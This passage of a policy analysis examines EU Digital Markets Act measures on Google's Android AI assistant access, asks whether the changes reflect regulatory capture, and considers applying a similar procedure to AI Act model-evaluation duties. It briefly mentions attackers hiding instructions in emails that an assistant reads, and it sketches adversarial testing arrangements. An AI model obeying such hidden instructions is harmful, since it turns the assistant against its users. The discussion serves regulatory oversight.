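Ribera Martínez also thinks the changes alter who can supervise Google. She draws on a distinction that the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz made in 1984 about how the US Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, the overseer looks for problems itself. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives outsiders the information and means to report problems, and steps in when they do. Regular public reports and documented interfaces support fire-alarm oversight because developers can compare what Google promised with what the phone does. With fewer reports and looser technical wording, the Commission has to do more of the testing itself, and she doubts it has the staff.

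### How much security explains

The case for stricter entry conditions is strong. An assistant that can read messages and operate other apps can do far more damage than a pair of headphones, whether its maker is dishonest or an attacker hides instructions in an email that the assistant reads. In its response to the draft, Apple (2026) warned of accidental audio recording, risks from access to data and apps, and conflicts with EU cybersecurity rules. These risks do not depend on Apple's motives, although Apple has a stake in the outcome because the same provision applies to the iPhone. Ribera Martínez herself thinks the Commission most likely changed its position because it considers AI agents a different kind of risk from connected devices.

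Not everyone thought the draft needed major changes. The think tank Bruegel called it substantive and well targeted in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper published two weeks before the final decision. De Streel and colleagues, who discuss access to platforms and data in general, accept some security screening as long as gatekeepers cannot use it to frustrate competition.

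However, security does not explain why Google should run the screening. In April, *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), from the free-market think-tank network EPICENTER, had proposed requiring certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act for deep access to the system, which would have tied entry to a public standard. Google knows Android's weaknesses better than any outside body, and a new certification scheme under public law might have taken longer to set up. These are practical reasons to involve Google, but they do not require letting it choose the body that hears its competitors' appeals.

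The later deadline coincides with the next major Android release, which is a plausible technical reason for it. Ribera Martínez suspects that the deadline came out of talks with Google, and both explanations may be true.

The cut in public reporting is the hardest change to defend. Public versions leave out confidential material by definition, so security cannot be the reason. Google must still write the reports for the Commission, so the change mainly saves it the work of preparing versions for publication. The timing is also awkward, because on 28 April, the day after it published the draft, the Commission conceded in its review of the DMA that it could share more relevant information with third parties about its talks with gatekeepers and the resulting changes. Less than three months later, it made most of Google's progress reports public only on request.

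The European Commission says that, on the same day as the Android decision, it ordered Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search, from January 2027. The order lets Google first assess whether a recipient poses serious security or data protection risks. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that Google has challenged both decisions at the General Court. A Google competition director warned that sharing people's searches without adequate safeguards could do "irreversible harm" to their privacy.

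Google's lawsuit is weak evidence against capture. A company with the regulator on its side would have less reason to sue, but Google can accept the concessions and still contest the rest. The decision also still forces Google to give competitors access that it had reserved for Gemini. However, final measures had also come out softer than the draft in the earlier case on Apple's request process. FSFE objected there to weaker requirements for technical documentation and to long deadlines, and warned that the Commission might normalise a restrictive system. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially as a regulator that expects objections may ask for more in a draft than it hopes to get. Among the Android changes, those on security look most like learning and those on reporting most like capture, but the public record does not show how Google influenced either.

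### Telling capture from learning

The best place to start checking for regulatory capture is the Commission's reasons for restricting the five features. If it published the attacks or test results that persuaded it, independent security researchers could try to reproduce them. Outsiders would have good reason to be suspicious if the restrictions rested mainly on Google's assurances. When Ribera Martínez wrote, six days after the decision, the Commission had released the measures but not its full reasoning.

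A longer record would also help. Technical talks should sometimes reveal that a feature is easier or safer to open than the gatekeeper claimed, so a regulator that learns from them should occasionally make its measures stricter between the draft and final decision. It would be worrying if every change benefited the gatekeeper, even if each had a reasonable explanation.

The certification scheme will provide more direct evidence from February 2027. An observer could check whether Google changes its draft criteria after rivals comment, whether Gemini would pass the same tests, and how many applicants fail and for what reasons. A high failure rate would prove little by itself, because some assistants may well be unsafe, but it would be stronger evidence if independent testers found the rejected assistants at least as secure as Gemini. The Commission could also ask for the public versions of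 Google's other reports at any time. This would take little effort and would let developers compare Google's account with their own experience.

If the scheme shuts out safe competitors, the Commission can reopen the decision on the ground that the measures are ineffective. If it refused despite independent test results, and gave no reason that outsiders could check, that would be much stronger evidence of capture than any of the changes it made in July.

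## Could the same procedure work for general-purpose AI?

The AI Act already gives the Commission most of the tools it uses under the DMA. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, test the model, request changes and impose fines. It can also talk to the provider in private at any stage. But it has no procedure in which it must publish draft instructions for one provider, take comments from outsiders and decide by a fixed date what a broad duty requires.

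### What the AI Act already provides

Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the duties on documentation and copyright, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended much of the Act in July 2026 but left both articles and the Commission's powers over model providers unchanged.

A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the Code of Practice. According to the European Commission, a provider that chooses other means must explain why they are adequate, and the Commission will assess the explanation. This resembles a gatekeeper's right to ask whether its measures are effective, but the assessment does not have to end in a published decision.

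The 2026 amendments state that following such a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission considers adequate. Article 56 allows the Commission to adopt binding common rules if it finds the Code inadequate. The Commission found the Code adequate, so it would have to revise that view before adopting them. The rules would apply to providers generally, not to one company.

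The AI Act provides for its own version of regulatory dialogue in *Article 91* and *Article 93*. Before requesting information or measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The dialogue is optional, and neither article sets a deadline or invites comments from third parties. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make them binding and declare the matter closed.

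Under Article 93, the Commission can request "appropriate measures" to comply with Article 53 and with Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there, but the provision does not mention Article 55. The Commission can therefore tell a provider to fix its copyright policy, but it has no equally clear power to tell the provider how to evaluate a dangerous model. It can request mitigation measures once its own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and it can have a model restricted or withdrawn.

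The European Commission can also impose a fine for breaching Article 55. *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can separately fine a provider for not taking a measure it requested, so these requests are closer to orders than the word suggests.

| | DMA, Article 8 | AI Act, for general-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The Commission, on its own initiative or at the gatekeeper's request | The AI Office may open a structured dialogue |
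| Draft measures | The Commission publishes them for comment | No publication or comment stage |
| Company's time to reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days, in proceedings that may lead to a fine |
| Deadline for a decision | Six months | None |
| Who writes the measures | The Commission | The Commission if it requests them, the provider if it offers commitments |
| Maximum fine for a first breach | 10% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

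The AI Office is otherwise well equipped. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and to anything else the provider's own employees can use. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the tests. As under the DMA, it can reopen a case if measures prove ineffective or it relied on misleading information.

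The 2026 rules for AI systems (finished products, such as chatbots, that companies build around models) come closer to the DMA's procedure. The AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. If it suspects a breach, its preliminary findings must explain the measures it is considering. It can accept commitments on any relevant duty, must give reasons if it rejects them as inadequate, and must publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance. The public still cannot comment on the draft. A company that makes both a chatbot and its model could face a published decision about the chatbot, while the Commission would not have to publish binding commitments about the model.

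### A year of private talks

Between August 2025 and August 2026, providers had duties that the European Commission could not yet enforce. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission asked them to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff and encouraged them to stay in close contact while training their most advanced models. It also promised to assume good faith where a provider had not yet carried out everything in the Code.

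*EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an official said in March that larger AI providers had been hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. This is one official's impression, and a company may withhold a data summary because copyright holders could use it in court, so withholding it is weak evidence of how open the company is about safety. Still, the pattern is roughly what Ayres and Braithwaite would expect when a regulator has to persuade companies without sanctions in reserve.

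The Commission did not plan to change its approach much once it had those sanctions. Its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice and says that the AI Office will continue or even intensify them. The formal powers are for cases where talks are not enough. The law firm WSGR finds it hard to predict how the AI Office will use these powers, and notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have called for strong enforcement.

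When private talks with Apple dragged on, the DMA allowed the Commission to open a specification proceeding without accusing Apple of a breach. If a developer and the AI Office disagree about what counts as adequate testing under Article 55 of the AI Act, the AI Office has few options between further talks and a case that could end in a fine.

### Proposals for a more formal dialogue

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, comes closest to proposing something in between. He sees benefits in routine information requests to everyone who signed the Code, which would reveal gaps before they become accepted practice. He also sees promise in early, transparent structured dialogue, in which providers make binding commitments before a dispute leads to fines. This could produce results without years of litigation, but he argues that if the dialogues ended in vague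 assurances, providers would conclude that the AI Office was unwilling to confront them.

Christoph takes as his models the commitments that companies offer in EU competition cases and the early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content and platforms. He does not mention DMA specification, and neither does the Commission when it explains its technical dialogues. The *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence*, from the High Level Group of digital regulators that advises on the DMA, discusses how the DMA applies to AI services and how regulators should cooperate, but does not suggest using specification for the AI Act's duties.

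None of these proposals cites DMA specification as its template, so the case for transferring it rests on analogy. A specification procedure for AI would start from Christoph's binding commitments and add a published draft, a right to comment and a deadline. The regulator would also have to work out what measures it wants and defend them in public, whereas under a commitments procedure the company proposes the measures and the regulator decides whether they are enough.

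### Where AI models differ from phones

Most people who complain under the DMA have something to sell, and they lose sales until the gatekeeper complies. If an AI developer tests a model carelessly, the risk falls on the public, most of whom do not know about it. Rival developers may know, but they could prefer a low standard that applies to them too.

The AI Act gives "downstream providers", the companies that build products on someone else's model, a right to complain. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing them. These companies have good reason to complain about missing documentation, but much less reason to investigate whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Copyright holders also have a strong motive to watch how developers treat their work. The DMA's reliance on interested outsiders would therefore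 transfer fairly well to the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53, but poorly to the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. Someone would have to be paid to do for Article 55 what rivals do for free under the DMA. The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, is an obvious candidate.

The results are also harder to check. An engineer can see whether a notification reaches another company's watch, and under Article 6(7) that watch should be able to do what Apple's own watch does. No equivalent benchmark exists for acceptable risk from a model. If testers fail to get dangerous help from it, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have had poor tools or too little time. The Commission could still specify who tests, what access they get, how long they have and what they must record. But a developer could follow all of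 these rules and still miss the danger, because they cover only how the testing is done.

Secrecy is a more manageable problem. Test questions lose their value if they end up in a model's training data, and a detailed account of a successful attack may help the next attacker. But the Commission could publish the rules for testing and keep the tests confidential. For other sensitive material, it could borrow from its rules on fines, which let a provider's outside lawyers and technical experts read most of the Commission's file unredacted if they agree not to share the contents. A few independent safety researchers could read the evidence behind a draft decision on similar terms. This would be a small version of Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, with less risk that a company stops sharing information for fear of leaks.

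### A hypothetical decision on model evaluation

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). Suppose legislators extended Article 93 to this duty and attached the DMA's procedure to it, and the Commission then opened a case in January 2027 on how one developer tests whether its models can carry out cyberattacks.

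By April, the Commission would have to send the developer its preliminary findings and publish draft measures. It might require the developer to:

- give testers a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests
- let an independent team work on it for six weeks before release
- repeat the tests after any large gain in ability
- report failed attempts as well as successful ones, with the time and tools used

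Evaluators, universities and downstream providers would then comment. Some might say that six weeks is too short for a serious attempt. The developer might reply that the wait would delay security fixes along with everything else. The developer might also propose a better arrangement, such as admitting the testers during training instead of at the end. The Commission would adopt its decision by July 2027.

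In the Android case, users will have waited about 18 months from the opening of proceedings to the main deadline in August 2027. On the same timetable, the testing rules would take effect in mid-2028. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, soon after the AI Act's duties began to apply, then GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. At that pace, a developer would release eight or nine more versions before the rules took effect.

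This comparison makes specification look slower than it needs to be. About two thirds of the Android timetable gives Google time to change its software, and a developer should be able to admit outside testers much sooner. The Commission also treats all versions a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, as one model, so a decision would not lapse with each new version from that run. It could lapse with the next pre-training run, so the Commission would do better to write measures that cover the developer's testing in general. It did something similar with Apple, which must share new functions of the listed features as they arrive.

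Even a six-month procedure is too slow to decide whether a particular version is safe to release. In an emergency, the Commission can use interim measures to keep a model off the market if it makes a preliminary finding of a breach and there is a risk of serious damage. Specification would be more useful for setting standing rules on how a developer tests its models. The Code can already set some of these rules, but it depends on providers' agreement. The Commission plans to consider formal updates to it at least every two years, with a faster route if large-scale, irreversible harm is imminent.

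The AI Office would also need enough people to write such a decision. Christoph says the unit for the most advanced models is small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI. The 2026 amendments require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but also give the office many AI systems to supervise. Specifying several duties for several developers at once could easily overwhelm it.

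### Capture and the Code of Practice

The drafting of the Code has already raised the question of capture. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), reports heated discussions about the Code. Independent experts wrote the text, with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society groups. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, objected that model providers had attended separate workshops with the drafters while civil society had far less access. They argued that this had helped the companies weaken the Code.

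The Commission had announced the separate workshops in advance. Its reason was that providers would have to apply the Code, and it said other participants would receive minutes. That is a fair reason to meet with providers, since the drafters could hardly write workable rules on testing without talking to the people who test models, but a weaker one for excluding critics. Unequal access alone does not establish capture, which also requires evidence that the companies turned the text against the public interest.

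Later events do not settle whether the Code favoured the industry. Most providers of the most advanced models signed it, but they might have done so because it was workable or because it was lenient. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the AI Act, so at least one large company did not think it favoured the industry.

The industry could also influence officials through the information it gives them. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in 2024 about industry influence on AI policy, mainly in the United States. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers take up. Nine mentioned "information management", in which companies control what policymakers learn. These are experts' impressions, not measurements, but the second concern fits the AI Office well. If large developers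 hold back information, its officials may come to see risks much as the developers describe them, even if no one lobbies for a weaker rule.

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, greater transparency and better access for public interest groups. The Commission's 2026 procedural rules cover part of this. Before appointing an outside expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must also declare their interests. However, Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and that many who are may have learned the work under contract to a developer. The rules let the provider raise concerns about an expert's independence but give third parties no such right,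 and a provider is unlikely to object to an expert who favors it.

A developer could still win concessions under a specification procedure, as the Android case shows. For instance, the Commission's draft might require an independent team to evaluate a model, and its final decision might let the developer choose the team. But outsiders could compare the two texts and ask why the Commission had changed its mind. If the developer instead offered to choose its own testers in a private dialogue under Article 93, and the Commission accepted, outsiders might never learn that the Commission had wanted something else.
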